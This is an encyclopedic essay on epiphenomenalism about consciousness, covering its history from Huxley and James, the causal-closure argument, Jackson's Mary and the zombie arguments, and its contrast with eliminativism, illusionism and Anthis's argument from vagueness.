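# Epiphenomenalism about consciousness

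## What does epiphenomenalism claim?

Epiphenomenalism is the view in the philosophy of mind that events in the brain produce conscious experience, but experience has no effect on the brain or anything else physical. For example, someone who touches a hot stove feels pain and pulls their hand away. According to epiphenomenalism, the nerves, brain and muscles cause the movement, and the pain accompanies it without helping to cause it, though most people would say it does. Aristotle's successors had similar disputes, but the modern view dates from the nineteenth century. It has always had more critics than defenders.

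Epiphenomenalism concerns only one meaning of the word "consciousness". *Consciousness and its Place in Nature* (Chalmers 2002) lists several abilities that people use the word for, including telling stimuli apart, reporting information, monitoring one's own internal states and controlling behaviour. When someone touches a hot stove, the brain uses all of these abilities. It registers the heat, withdraws the hand, stores a memory of the stove and produces the words "that hurts". The burn also hurts, and there is something it is like to have it. Epiphenomenalism is about this felt side, which philosophers call phenomenal consciousness, or simply experience. They call the individual felt qualities, such as the hurt of a burn, the taste of coffee or the look of red, qualia. Using these terms doesn't commit anyone to a view of what experience ultimately is, so they are open both to materialists,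 who think that everything is physical, and to dualists, who think that experience is something further.

Epiphenomenalists deny that the feeling of pain has any effects, but they accept that abilities such as reporting and self-monitoring are useful. These abilities are brain processes with many effects, so proof that they help an animal survive would not refute epiphenomenalism.

### The claims and the causal picture

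The view comes to three claims:

1. Experience exists.
2. Physical events in the brain cause it.
3. It has no physical effects.

The first claim separates epiphenomenalism from eliminativism, whose supporters deny that phenomenal consciousness exists. The third claim applies to speech too, because speech is physical. As Chalmers points out, a sensation of red would then play no causal part in someone's saying "I am experiencing red now".

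The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism* (1999) includes a small diagram of the causal relations. Its author, William Robinson, defends the view. In the diagram, P1 is the state of the brain at one moment, M is the experience that goes with it, and P2 and P3 are the brain states that come next. Arrows run from P1 to M, from P1 to P2, and from P2 to P3, and the chain continues until muscles contract, but no arrow leaves M. When someone touches a hot stove, P1 is the brain activity that the heat causes, M is the pain, and the later states include the commands to the arm.

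This view also accounts for the strong impression that pain does something. Suppose that P1 is the only cause of both M and P2. Then P2 follows M as reliably as if M had caused it. Even the statement "if M had not occurred, P2 would not have occurred" is true under normal conditions, since M would have been missing only if P1 had been. Robinson compares M to a barometer, which falls before a storm but does not cause it, even though there would probably have been no storm if the barometer had not fallen. The regular succession of pain and wincing, or of fear and a racing heart, therefore fits the epiphenomenalist's diagram as well as it fits common sense, and observing more of it will not show which is right.

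### Versions of the view

Robinson (2019), in *Notes to Epiphenomenalism*, distinguishes a version on which mental events have no effects at all from a weaker one on which they may affect other mental events but not physical events, even indirectly. An example from William James's *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) illustrates the difference. Someone hears good news and feels joy, and we naturally think that the awareness of the news caused the joy. On the no-effects version, the awareness did not cause the joy. One brain event caused another, and the awareness accompanied the first while the joy accompanied the second. On the weaker version, the awareness may have caused the joy, provided that the joy has no physical effects. If the joy made the person smile, the awareness would have had an indirect physical effect. Robinson ignores the distinction in his main article because the arguments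 for and against the two versions are nearly the same.

It also matters which mental states the view covers. Beliefs and desires have content that a sentence can state, such as that the shop is open or that there should be milk in the house. Felt qualities such as pains and tastes are different, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, crediting the philosopher Keith Campbell, cautions that an argument about one kind may not carry over to the other. It is fairly natural to understand a belief by what it leads people to do and infer, and on that understanding a belief with no effects would be strange. The hurt of a pain does not seem to be defined by its effects in the same way. Recent defenders therefore mostly confine the view to felt qualities and allow that beliefs cause behaviour.

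If pain caused the belief that one is in pain, and that belief caused someone to groan or call a doctor, then pain would have a physical effect. An epiphenomenalist about pain therefore has to say either that pain does not cause the belief or that the belief has no physical effects.

Another variant arises for philosophers who think that every particular mental event is a brain event. Brain events have effects, but an event may produce a given effect through only some of its properties. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism* illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Fred Dretske, in which a soprano sings the word "freedom" on a high C and a window shatters. The pitch and loudness break the glass, and the meaning of the word has nothing to do with it. Similarly, a pain might be a brain event that moves the arm through its electrical and chemical properties,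 while its painfulness makes no difference to what it causes.

Philosophers call this view property epiphenomenalism, to distinguish it from the older event epiphenomenalism, on which mental events cause nothing at all. The Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad had already covered both in a 1925 definition, quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Mental Causation*. He defined epiphenomenalism as the view that mental events either are not causes or are causes only by virtue of their physiological characteristics.

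### Neighbouring positions

The event form of epiphenomenalism is a kind of dualism. It holds that experience is distinct from the physical and that causation runs only from the physical to experience. Georgiev, who attacks the view in *The Causal Consciousness*, calls it "one-way dualism". Interactionists are dualists who hold that causation runs both ways. Descartes, the most famous of them, held in 1649 that the mind could make small changes in the pineal gland, a structure deep in the brain. Parallelists hold that mental and physical events keep step without either causing the other. Identity theorists hold that a pain is a brain event, and so has whatever effects that brain event has.

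One-way dualism does not require belief in souls. Chalmers notes that it is compatible with two kinds of substance, or with one kind that has both physical and experiential properties. The Genevan naturalist Charles Bonnet sketched the view as early as 1755, describing the soul as "a mere spectator of the movements of its body". He remarked that the hypothesis removes the difficulty of conceiving how the soul acts on the body, but not of conceiving how the body acts on the soul. Anyone who rejects interactionism only because causation between mind and matter seems unintelligible has the same problem with P1 causing M.

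### Closure, laws, supervenience and zombies

Causal closure is the principle that every physical event that has a sufficient cause has a sufficient physical cause. A sufficient cause is one that is enough to bring the event about. James, who opposed epiphenomenalism, gave an example of what closure would mean. Someone with complete knowledge of Shakespeare's nervous system and surroundings could explain why his hand made each mark and erasure in the manuscript of *Hamlet* without mentioning a thought. Chalmers observes that closure supplies much of the motivation for epiphenomenalism, though it is not part of the definition. Closure alone does not imply that experience has no effects, since identity theorists accept closure and count pains among the physical causes.

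Dualists hold that experience is something over and above the physical, and they appeal to psychophysical laws to connect the two. These are laws of nature, additional to those of physics, that determine which physical states give rise to which experiences. Chalmers treats them as basic, like the fundamental laws of physics, so they can't be derived from anything deeper. Interactionists think some of these laws run from experience to the brain, whereas epiphenomenalists think they all run from the brain to experience.

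One set of facts supervenes on another when the first cannot differ unless the second does. For example, the temperature of a gas supervenes on the motion of its molecules. The temperature cannot change unless the motion does, although many different patterns of motion give the same temperature. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi, 2026) treats the supervening level as a function of the base level, so each state of the base fixes exactly one state of the supervening level.

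Epiphenomenalists can agree that experience supervenes on the brain, in the sense that two people in exactly the same brain state cannot differ in experience as long as the psychophysical laws hold. Materialists make the stronger claim that the physical facts fix the facts about experience without any further laws, just as the motion of molecules fixes temperature.

A zombie, in philosophy, is an imagined physical duplicate of a person that behaves identically but has no experience. Hardly anyone thinks that zombies exist, and Chalmers says that the laws of our world probably rule them out. The dispute is over whether zombies could have existed if the laws had been different. An epiphenomenalist can describe a world of zombies by keeping all of physics and removing the psychophysical laws, which link physical states to experience. Because epiphenomenalists hold that experience has no physical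 effects, this removal changes nothing physical, and the zombies still wince, say "that hurts" and write books on consciousness. This does not work for an interactionist, who holds that experience causes some physical events. Without experience, those events would lose a cause, and something else would have to replace it to keep the behaviour the same.

### The name

The view predates the term "epiphenomenalism". Its best-known statement is *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History*, an address that the biologist Thomas Henry Huxley gave to the British Association for the Advancement of Science and published in 1874. Huxley described consciousness as a "collateral product" of the body's working, with no more power to modify that working than a steam-whistle has to modify the machinery of a locomotive. He also compared consciousness to the sound a clock's bell makes when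 struck.

Huxley began with animals, drawing on experiments with frogs and the case of a soldier with a brain injury, and then extended the conclusion to people: "We are conscious automata". He stated the key point cautiously, writing that in humans, as in animals, there is "no proof" that any state of consciousness causes a change in the motion of the organism's matter. The whistle comparison quickly drew attention, and the Spectator quoted the sentence on 7 November 1874, praising it as lucid and forcible.

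Later writers also credited Huxley with the name, and the psychologist William McDougall did so without qualification in 1911. Robinson searched Huxley's published work and did not find the term. The earliest use he could find is in James's chapter "The Automaton-Theory", where James wrote that on this theory the mind would be present only as an 'epiphenomenon', an "inert spectator". James put the term in quotation marks and otherwise called the view the automaton-theory. The "-ism" form appears, with a hyphen, in the journal *Mind* in 1893. Doctors of the period used "epiphenomenon" for a symptom that accompanies a disease without contributing to its course. Robinson guesses that philosophers took the word from medicine, possibly through James, who had studied it.

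James also illustrated the view with three comparisons. A melody comes from a harp string but neither slows nor speeds up its vibrations, and a shadow moves alongside a pedestrian without affecting the steps. The third, which he took from the English philosopher Shadworth Hodgson, is a mosaic whose stones hold one another in place while the colours on them support nothing.

### The strict sense and the loose one

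None of these comparisons is exact, because every physical by-product has physical effects. A whistle draws steam from the boiler, a shadow cools the ground, and a melody carries away some of the string's energy, which is partly why the string falls silent. But the whistle and the shadow play no useful part in the processes they accompany.

"Epiphenomenal" has two senses. In the strict, philosophical sense, something is epiphenomenal if it has no physical effects at all. In the loose sense, common in the sciences, it is epiphenomenal if it has no useful function. The thump of a heartbeat is epiphenomenal only in the loose sense. It does nothing to move the blood, but it moves the air, the stethoscope and the doctor's eardrum, and doctors use it to diagnose disease. Evidence that experience is epiphenomenal in the loose sense is therefore only weak evidence that it is epiphenomenal in the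 strict sense. Even if an experimenter shows that a feeling plays no part in a task, the participant can still describe the feeling afterwards, and only the strict epiphenomenalist denies that the feeling helped cause that description.

In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), the American philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished the claim that experience has no effects whatever from the sense illustrated by Huxley's whistle, which has effects but no role in running the engine. One complaint about Dennett is that he shifted from the first sense to the second, and so answered whether experience is useful instead of whether it has effects. This is a harsh charge against a writer who drew the distinction himself. But the complaint has a sound point, which Ohmura and colleagues also make when they say that redefining the term does not resolve the problem. They keep the philosophers' definition. The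 claim that pain has no physical effects at all is true or false whatever biologists mean by the term.

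## Why would anyone believe that experience does nothing?

People tend to arrive at epiphenomenalism by argument, and against their first inclination. The philosopher Anthony Rudd described it as a theory of last resort, which people adopt only because the alternatives strike them as even less plausible. Robinson (2003), in *Epiphenomenalism, Naturally*, quotes the remark and disagrees. He thinks the view follows from assumptions that anyone who knows some neuroscience will find natural. The main argument is short:

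1. Every physical event that has a sufficient cause has a sufficient physical cause.
2. Experience is not physical.
3. Behaviour does not routinely have two separate sufficient causes.
4. Therefore, experience does not cause behaviour.

Robinson supports Premise 1, causal closure, by tracing how an action comes about. An arm moves because muscles contract, and muscles contract because motor neurons release chemicals. A neuron releases its chemicals when an electrical pulse reaches the end of its fibre. The pulse travels because ions pass through gates in the cell's membrane, and each gate opens because of what has just happened next to it. Given these details, Robinson finds it unbelievable that an immaterial mind acts on the brain somewhere, though someone who thinks only vaguely about the brain may be able to imagine it. Nobody has followed a whole decision through the brain ion by ion,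 so the evidence for closure is that physiologists keep finding physical causes wherever they look.

If Descartes's pineal gland changes shape without any physical force acting on it, then the physical account of motion is false, even if the gland is small and the change is slight.

Premise 3 rules out a compromise on which the brain event and the pain are each enough to move the hand. Such double causes do occur, as when a man dies of a heart attack brought on by fright just as a bullet enters his heart, but it would be strange if every wince and every "ouch" were a coincidence of this sort. Critics of epiphenomenalism also want pain to make a difference, and on this compromise it wouldn't, because if the brain event was enough, the hand would have moved without the pain. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, nobody would ever have a reason to bring in the mental cause,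 since the physical one would already account for everything anyone observed.

The conclusion is only that experience has no physical effects, so parallelists could accept all four lines. Huxley argued separately that the brain causes experience. He wrote that anyone who runs a pin into himself can confirm that a change in the nervous system comes immediately before the feeling. He thought we have as much right to say that this change causes the feeling as to say that hammering an iron rod produces heat.

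Robinson also draws on the German psychologist Wilhelm Wundt, who noted in 1912 that even a simple sensation goes with a very complicated combination of nerve processes. The causes of behaviour are complicated nerve processes too. So either the complex brain activity that produces the sensation goes on to produce the behaviour, or the simple sensation produces complex brain activity of its own. A novelist might need three or four pages to describe two seconds of experience accurately, while reporting those two seconds takes millions of transactions between neurons. Robinson concludes that the experience contains too little information to determine the brain activity behind the report.

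This argument is weaker than it looks. Pressing a button can start a very complicated machine because the complexity is already in the machine. An interactionist can likewise say that pain only has to change the activity of a few cells and the brain's wiring does the rest. Wundt's observation makes the purely neural hypothesis more economical, but the case for epiphenomenalism still rests mainly on causal closure.

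### Which premise each rival rejects

Chalmers sorts theories of consciousness into six types, A to F, and adds a type O for views on which behaviour has double causes. Much of this classification depends on what he calls the epistemic gap, meaning that someone who knew every physical truth still could not work out the truths about experience.

| Type | Position | Response to the argument |
|---|---|---|
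| A | Materialism without a gap: explaining what the brain does explains everything | Rejects premise 2 |
| B | Materialism with a gap in our knowledge only: pain is a brain state, although nobody could deduce this | Rejects premise 2 |
| C | Materialism with a gap that science will eventually close | Rejects premise 2 |
| D | Interactionism | Rejects premise 1 |
| E | Epiphenomenalism | Accepts every premise |
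| F | Russellian monism | Accepts premise 1, but denies that experience is separate from the physical causes |
| O | Dualism with double causes | Rejects premise 3 |

Interactionism is often thought to conflict with physics, and Chalmers set it aside in 1996 partly for that reason. He later called the argument from physics "much too glib". On the standard formulation of quantum mechanics, a physical system evolves deterministically most of the time, and this often leaves an object in a superposition, such as a combination of two positions. When someone makes a measurement, the superposition collapses into one definite outcome, and the earlier physical state doesn't determine which. Physicists disagree about what counts as a measurement, and an interactionist can propose that conscious observation causes the collapse.

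Premise 1 does not obviously forbid this, because it concerns only events that have sufficient causes. But several interpretations of quantum mechanics involve no collapse, or give measurement no special role. Chalmers also objects that if outcomes follow the usual probabilities, it is hard to see how experience steers behaviour in any interesting way, and if they don't, the theory conflicts with quantum mechanics.

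Russellian monists place experience inside the physical causes. Bertrand Russell pointed out in the 1920s that physicists describe mass by what it does, such as resisting acceleration, and do not say what has this tendency. If experience, or something that underlies it, is the intrinsic nature of matter, then it is present wherever matter acts, and closure does not rule it out as a cause. Whether experience is "not physical" on this view depends on whether "physical" covers only the behavior physicists describe or also the thing that behaves that way. Chalmers thinks the view's most serious problem is explaining how the natures of countless particles could add up to one person's unified experience.

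Jaegwon Kim's exclusion argument uses similar premises against the many materialists who distinguish mental properties from the neural properties that underlie them.

### Two routes to dualism

Materialists count pain among the physical causes, so the argument supports epiphenomenalism only for someone who already accepts dualism, as Robinson says. Premise 2 needs a separate argument.

Robinson appeals to examples such as the pink afterimage that people see on a white wall after staring at something green. There is no pink spot on the wall, and presumably none in the brain, yet the colour seems to be present. He can hardly make sense of the idea that pink could be the same property as a certain ratio of firing rates among neurons. Persuading materialists who don't find this convincing would take an argument with less contestable premises.

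In *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982), the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Fred, who sorts ripe tomatoes into two groups with perfect consistency because he sees two colours where everyone else sees only red. Jackson argued that scientists could learn everything about Fred's eyes and brain and still not know what the extra colour is like.

Jackson's second and more famous character is Mary, a brilliant scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room, learning about the world from a black-and-white television. She knows all the physical facts about colour vision. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism*, these include everything in completed physics, chemistry and neurophysiology, and the causal and functional roles of every state. Then she leaves the room and sees something red. Jackson thought it obvious that she learns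 what it is like to see red. Since she already had all the physical information, he concluded that some information is not physical.

Jackson did not claim that the idea was new. Broad had already imagined an archangel who knew the exact structure of ammonia but could not predict its smell. In *Frank Jackson, Latter Day Physicalist*, an interview in The Philosophers' Magazine, Jackson recalled that the paper began as a lunchtime talk. The psychology department at his university had heard that he was one of the few dualists left and invited him to explain why.

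Some type-A materialists reply that Mary gains only an ability, such as the ability to recognise or imagine red. Type-B materialists say that she learns an old fact in a new way, like someone who knows all about H2O and then discovers that it is water. Paul Churchland objected that "knows about" changes its meaning between the premises, and Jackson answered that the argument depends on what Mary knows, whatever kind of knowledge it is. The story makes a strong case that physical knowledge leaves something out. Dualists conclude that there are two kinds of fact, while type-B materialists conclude that there are two ways of knowing one kind.

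The other route starts from zombies. Chalmers gives the argument in this form:

1. It is conceivable that there are zombies.
2. If zombies are conceivable, they are possible.
3. If zombies are possible, then consciousness is not physical.

The reasoning behind the last step is that if a world could be physically identical to ours and still lack experience, then experience in our world must be something additional to the physical facts.

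Jackson was a dualist when he wrote the 1982 paper, but he thought this a poor argument to use on opponents, since some of them sincerely deny that such a duplicate is possible. In *Zombies! Zombies?* (2008), the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that being able to conceive of something does not show that it is possible, because we may have missed a contradiction. Someone who has checked only 3, 5 and 7 may see nothing wrong with the idea that all odd numbers are prime.

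Type-B materialists add that people can conceive of water without H2O, although water could not have been anything else. Chalmers replies that someone with a complete physical description of the world could deduce that the stuff in the lakes is H2O, but on the type-B view nobody could deduce that a brain state is a pain. The link between them would be a brute fact, and he says that elsewhere in science the only such brute links are fundamental laws, which connect distinct things. A type-B materialist therefore has to hold that consciousness is a unique exception. This is a weakness in the view but not a contradiction, and the zombie argument settles little for anyone who accepts the exception.

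### Zombies without epiphenomenalism

Yudkowsky treats believing that zombies are possible as believing in epiphenomenalism. He asks why anyone who believes in something nonphysical would deny that it has any effects, when Descartes's version, in which the soul acts, seems simpler. One reader, a self-described fan of epiphenomenalism, pointed out in a comment that Chalmers does not commit himself to the view.

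If the zombie argument works, it shows that experience is something over and above the physical, but not that experience does nothing. Interactionists, epiphenomenalists and Russellian monists (types D, E and F) all accept the first claim in some form. An interactionist can accept that there might have been a world with exactly the same physical events as ours and no experience, as long as chance or some other cause produced the events that experience causes here. Such a world would be peculiar, but the argument requires only that it be possible. Russellian monists can say that the zombie world has the same structure as ours, with particles that attract and repel in the same patterns, but lacks the intrinsic nature that matter has here. On their view, that nature is experience or makes it up, and it does the attracting and repelling in our world, so experience has physical effects.

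Yudkowsky reaches epiphenomenalism by describing a more specific zombie world, in which atoms move under the same physical laws as ours and those laws account for every movement, including the typing of philosophy papers. If such a world is possible and our own physics is just as complete, interactionism is false. But this argument relies on premise 1, the completeness of physics. That premise also answers his question about Descartes, since epiphenomenalists deny that experience has effects because physical causes seem sufficient without it.

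### Huxley's frogs and the sergeant

Huxley reached the view from physiology, not from thought experiments about Mary or zombies. *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History* first describes a man whose spinal cord has been cut. He cannot feel or move his legs, but if someone tickles his soles, his legs draw up as vigorously as ever. If an experimenter puts acetic acid on the side of a frog with a severed cord, the frog wipes it off with the nearer foot, or eventually with the other foot if the nearer one is held. A frog that has lost only the front part of its brain can live for months, sitting still. It swims if someone throws it into water, and if it is placed on a hand that slowly turns over, it climbs over the edge and settles on the other side. When something irritates its skin, it jumps and steers around a book in its path, although it otherwise seems blind. Huxley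 repeated some of these experiments himself.

His human case came from a French physician, Dr Mesnet. A bullet had fractured the skull of a 27-year-old sergeant, known as F., at the battle of Bazeilles. Some months later he began having attacks that lasted 15 to 30 hours and returned every few weeks. During an attack he walked, ate, smoked and dressed as usual, but he showed no reaction to pins or strong electric shocks, and he drank vinegar as readily as water. Once, in a garden, Mesnet's staff put F.'s cane into his hand. He felt its curved handle, seemed to listen, and called out to a comrade that at least twenty of the enemy were coming. Then he reached behind his back as if for a cartridge, lay down behind a tree, and followed the imaginary soldiers with the cane at his shoulder.

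On another occasion he was writing a letter when someone repeatedly pulled away the top sheet of paper. Each time, he kept writing on the sheet below. At the end he read over the last page, which was blank except for his signature, and put in corrections where the missing words would have been.

If the frogs and the sergeant felt nothing, then a nervous system can produce flexible, apparently purposeful behaviour without experience. This undermines one common reason for thinking that experience must help cause such behaviour, namely that nothing else could produce it. But Huxley could not show that they felt nothing. He admitted that no one could prove whether the sergeant was conscious, and that logic could not refute someone who insisted that a severed spinal cord had a consciousness of its own. He relied on the analogy with the injured man, who says that he feels nothing in his legs.

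A larger problem is that even if a frog can swim without experience, experience may still contribute when an intact frog swims, just as a ship that can drift to port may also get there under sail. Huxley wrote that the frog hops and swims "quite as well without consciousness", but by his own account the frog without its forebrain would starve rather than feed itself. The brain-injured sergeant could not find a tobacco pouch held in front of his eyes. Both had lost something that mattered to behaviour. The injury had damaged the brain and may also have removed experience, so we cannot tell from these cases which loss made the difference. More recent experiments on the timing of decisions raise a similar difficulty.

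Huxley seems to have understood the limits of his argument, since he claimed only that there was no proof that consciousness moves the body. He had reason to think the body's machinery could do a great deal, and the closure argument adds the claim that it does everything.

### Is it obviously absurd?

The most common and shortest objection is that it is obvious that pain makes us pull away and thoughts make us speak, and no argument could be more certain than that. The American philosopher Richard Taylor gave a well-known statement of this objection in 1963. Robinson suspects that it has persuaded more people than any other.

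Jackson replies that nobody can see what causes what. Pain may come before a wince without causing it, as a falling barometer comes before a storm. He gives the example of a Western in which the image of Lee Marvin's fist seems, to an untutored viewer, to knock back the image of John Wayne's head. The same thing happens in one Western after another, but anyone who knows about film and projectors knows that neither image affects the other.

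When someone touches a hot stove, the hand pulls back before the pain arrives. So pain is not necessary for the withdrawal, although most people would say afterwards that they let go because it hurt. Robinson suggests that milder cases may work the same way without our noticing. He does not claim more, because a fast reflex does not show that pain has no effect when someone limps for a week or books a dentist's appointment.

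These replies show that it isn't obvious that pain affects behaviour, but they don't give a reason to believe that pain is like the barometer. We can force a barometer's needle down and see that no storm follows, and we can inspect the projector, but nobody can take away a pain while leaving its brain state in place. The comparison works only if the brain state is enough to cause the behaviour and the pain is distinct from that state, so it depends on premises 1 and 2.

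A related worry is that if epiphenomenalism were true, our actions would not be our own. Robinson answers that moving one's arm and having someone else move it involve different brain states, which can produce different feelings. An epiphenomenalist can also distinguish actions produced by a healthy brain in normal conditions from those caused by disease or manipulation.

### The defenders, and one who changed his mind

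Shadworth Hodgson stated the view plainly in *The Theory of Practice* in 1870, four years before Huxley's address. The mathematician W. K. Clifford and the psychiatrist Henry Maudsley also argued for it in the nineteenth century. Keith Campbell defended a version in 1970. Robinson has defended the view since the early 1980s and remains its most persistent advocate.

Jackson's 1982 defence was narrower than Huxley's. He argued only that qualia might make no difference to the physical world, and left open whether they affect other mental states. Critics complain that such qualia are an excrescence, because they explain nothing and fit nowhere in science. Jackson conceded that we cannot understand how they fit, but denied that this counts against them. Evolution equipped us to understand what we need to survive, and he saw no reason to expect that to include everything in the universe. As an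 illustration, he imagined intelligent sea slugs whose philosophers wrongly insist that slug science can describe everything. Chalmers does count the poor fit against epiphenomenalism. He finds the view coherent and free of fatal problems, but inelegant, because it leaves experience only weakly connected to the rest of nature.

Jackson later gave up both epiphenomenalism and the argument from Mary. In the interview he called his defence of epiphenomenalism "a triumph of philosophical ingenuity over common sense". In *Postscript on Qualia* he reasons that Mary's new knowledge of what red is like has purely physical causes, since interactionism is false. We should not hold opinions that go beyond what the best account of their causes requires, so Mary is not entitled to conclude that she has discovered something nonphysical. He suggests that she has the strong impression of having done so because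 seeing red gives her complicated information about relations and functions unusually quickly and easily, which makes it feel like contact with a simple, intrinsic quality. *Mind and Illusion* describes the dispute as a clash between strong intuitions and what we learn from science about the mind, and by then Jackson sided with science.

He had kept premise 1 and used it to argue against premise 2, without finding a gap in physics or learning anything new about colour vision. If only physical events cause our beliefs about experience, he reasoned, then those beliefs are not evidence for anything non-physical. Robinson accepts that physical events cause everything we say about our experiences, but he remains a dualist. He rejects the assumption that a person can know only what has an effect on them.

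## How does it differ from saying that consciousness does not exist?

Epiphenomenalism holds that conscious experience exists but has no effects, whereas eliminativism denies that it exists. People sometimes mistake the first view for the second, because a pain with no effects can sound much like no pain at all. When a dentist drills a tooth, epiphenomenalists and eliminativists agree about the drill, the nerves, the flinch and the patient's "ow". Epiphenomenalists add that the tooth hurts, and that this hurt is a real thing, which the brain produces. Eliminativists deny that there is any such further thing, even if the patient sincerely insists that there is.

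Two questions sort the main views: whether phenomenal consciousness exists, and whether it has physical effects.

| View | Does phenomenal consciousness exist? | Does it have physical effects? |
|---|---|---|
| Epiphenomenalism | Yes | No |
| Interactionism | Yes | Yes |
| Identity theory | Yes | Yes |
| Eliminativism | No | The question does not arise |

Interactionists and identity theorists give the same answers as each other, but only interactionists think that experience is non-physical. Parallelists would give the same answers as epiphenomenalists, but they deny that the brain causes experience.

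Epiphenomenalists and eliminativists both expect a patient to flinch at a dentist's drill, so the patient's behaviour can't decide between them. They may still differ over why the patient should get an anaesthetic. An epiphenomenalist can say that drilling feels bad and that this is reason enough, even though the feeling has no physical effects. An eliminativist has to explain why drilling is bad without appealing to such a feeling. Brian Tomasik defends a form of eliminativism in *The Eliminativist Approach to Consciousness* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2014). He thinks nothing of ethical importance would be lost if we spoke only of physical processes, because the brain activity of people we call conscious differs clearly from that of people we call unconscious.

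### Denying the thing and dropping the word

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* uses "eliminativism" for the broad claim that common sense is badly mistaken about the mind, and that at least some of the mental states people ordinarily talk about do not exist. An eliminativist in this sense could reject beliefs and desires but still accept that pains exist. Only eliminativism about phenomenal consciousness conflicts directly with epiphenomenalism.

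Irvine and Sprevak (2018), in *Eliminativism about consciousness*, also distinguish entity eliminativists, who say that a thing does not exist, from discourse eliminativists, who say that scientists should stop talking about it. People can hold either view without the other. For example, the physicist Ernst Mach denied that atoms exist but thought physicists should keep talking about them because it helped them make predictions.

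Early psychologists trained people to observe their own minds, but disagreed over whether some thoughts contain no images. Both sides appealed to introspection, and nobody could find an unbiased way to compare the evidence. Behaviourists concluded that psychologists should study only what is publicly observable. B. F. Skinner wrote in 1953 that he did not deny that inner states exist, but thought them irrelevant to the analysis of behaviour.

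Irvine argues separately for dropping the word "consciousness" from science. An experimenter can flash a shape very briefly and make people choose between "square" and "circle". This measure is stable and unbiased, but it often counts people as seeing things that they say they did not see. The experimenter can instead ask people what they saw. This comes closer to what people say about their experience, but the results vary with how the experimenter asks. The two kinds of measure regularly conflict, and they point to different mechanisms in the brain. Irvine sees no acceptable way to choose between them, and proposes that researchers just name the measure they used.

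An epiphenomenalist could accept all of this. If experience has no physical effects, psychologists can leave it out without losing any explanation of behaviour. But an epiphenomenalist has to reject entity eliminativism. Entity eliminativists can still keep talking about consciousness, just as, in Irvine and Sprevak's example, a psychologist who studied children's dreams might well talk about Santa Claus and unicorns without believing that they exist.

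Dennett gave the best-known argument for entity eliminativism in 1988. He described qualia as ineffable, intrinsic, private and directly accessible to the person who has them, and argued that nothing fits this description. For example, when someone comes to like strong red wine with age, either the wine now tastes different to them or it tastes the same and they have come to enjoy that taste. Dennett thought they could not tell which by introspection, although they should easily be able to if they had direct access to their qualia. Many defenders of qualia reply that their view does not depend on this description. They claim only that there is something it is like to taste the wine, which the argument does not refute.

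### Illusionism

The most prominent recent form of entity eliminativism is illusionism. Keith Frankish's *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness* (2016) explains it by comparison with psychokinesis, the supposed power to move objects by thought alone. Scientists faced with an apparent case could accept it and revise physics, accept it and explain it by known forces such as electromagnetism, or treat it as an illusion and explain how it arises. Dualists take the first approach to experience, and most physicalists take the second. Illusionists take the third, denying that experiences have felt qualities and trying to explain why they seem to.

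On this account, introspection gives us a partial and distorted view of our own sensory states, misrepresenting their complicated physical properties as something simple, such as the redness of red. Frankish calls the physical property behind the illusion "quasi-phenomenal". It has no felt quality but causes us to represent one. He borrows an analogy from the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey. The Penrose triangle is a drawing of a solid object that could not exist in three dimensions, but Richard Gregory built an ungainly object that looks just like it from one angle. From that angle, the object still looks impossible to a viewer who knows that it isn't.

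Many physicalists think felt qualities are real but less strange than they seem, since they are not truly private or ineffable. Frankish holds the stronger view that felt qualities do not exist.

Frankish prefers the name "illusionism" because "eliminativism" suggests that belief in phenomenal consciousness is just a theoretical error, whereas he thinks the belief is as stubborn as an optical illusion. "Eliminativism" also suggests a wholesale rejection of everyday psychology, and that talk of felt qualities has no use. Frankish expects such talk to continue in daily life, just as a playgoer can say that King Lear's anguish was heart-breaking although nobody on the stage was in anguish. Irvine and Sprevak still class illusionism as entity eliminativism and think its supporters avoid the label for rhetorical reasons. They are right about the classification, since Frankish does deny that phenomenal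 consciousness exists. But his point about everyday talk is more than rhetoric, because denying that phenomenal consciousness exists does not require people to stop talking about it.

The philosopher John Searle objected that with consciousness, the appearance is the reality, so if it seems to me that I am in pain, then I am. Frankish answers that this depends on what "seems" means. If seeming to be in pain means having an experience that feels like pain, Searle is trivially right. But illusionists mean that a person's brain represents the person as being in pain, and that representation can be false.

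This answer removes the contradiction, but illusionists still have to explain how a brain with no felt qualities comes to represent them so vividly. Frankish calls this the illusion problem. Jesse Prinz doubts that it is easier than the problem it replaces, since explaining how mere matter could have a vivid illusion of feeling may be as hard as explaining how it could feel. Katalin Balog asks where the false representations get their content. We can think of Pegasus by combining wings and horses, which exist, but on the illusionist view there are no real felt qualities to combine. Frankish suggests that the content comes from the part these representations play in our thinking, though he admits that this is not yet a worked-out theory.

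### The argument from vagueness

Jacy Reese Anthis also denies that consciousness exists, but on the basis of language. *Consciousness Semanticism* (2022) gives the argument in six steps, which come down to this:

1. The common definitions of consciousness, such as "what it is like" to be something, are imprecise.
2. Common questions, such as "Is this entity conscious?", assume that there is a precise answer.
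3. A property exists only if someone with all relevant knowledge and power could sort things by whether, and how far, they have it.
4. Nobody could sort things by an imprecise definition.
5. Therefore, the property of consciousness does not exist.

Anthis illustrates the fourth step with an invented word. Someone draws circles, triangles and squiggles, points to one and calls it a "baltad". If that person has no rule in mind, nobody can find out which of the other shapes are baltads, however carefully they study the drawings. Anthis thinks we are in the same position when we attend to our own experience and then ask whether a computer program has it too.

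The argument depends mostly on the standard for existence in its third step. By that standard, baldness, wetness and brightness do not exist either, as Anthis accepts. He also says that readers who define existence differently may not be persuaded, and that they can take him to be asking whether consciousness is vaguer than we make it out to be. He accepts what a person with a burn can point to in their own case, which he calls consciousness-as-self-reference and treats as a datum. He denies that there is a fact of the matter about which other things are conscious, but illusionists deny a good deal more than this.

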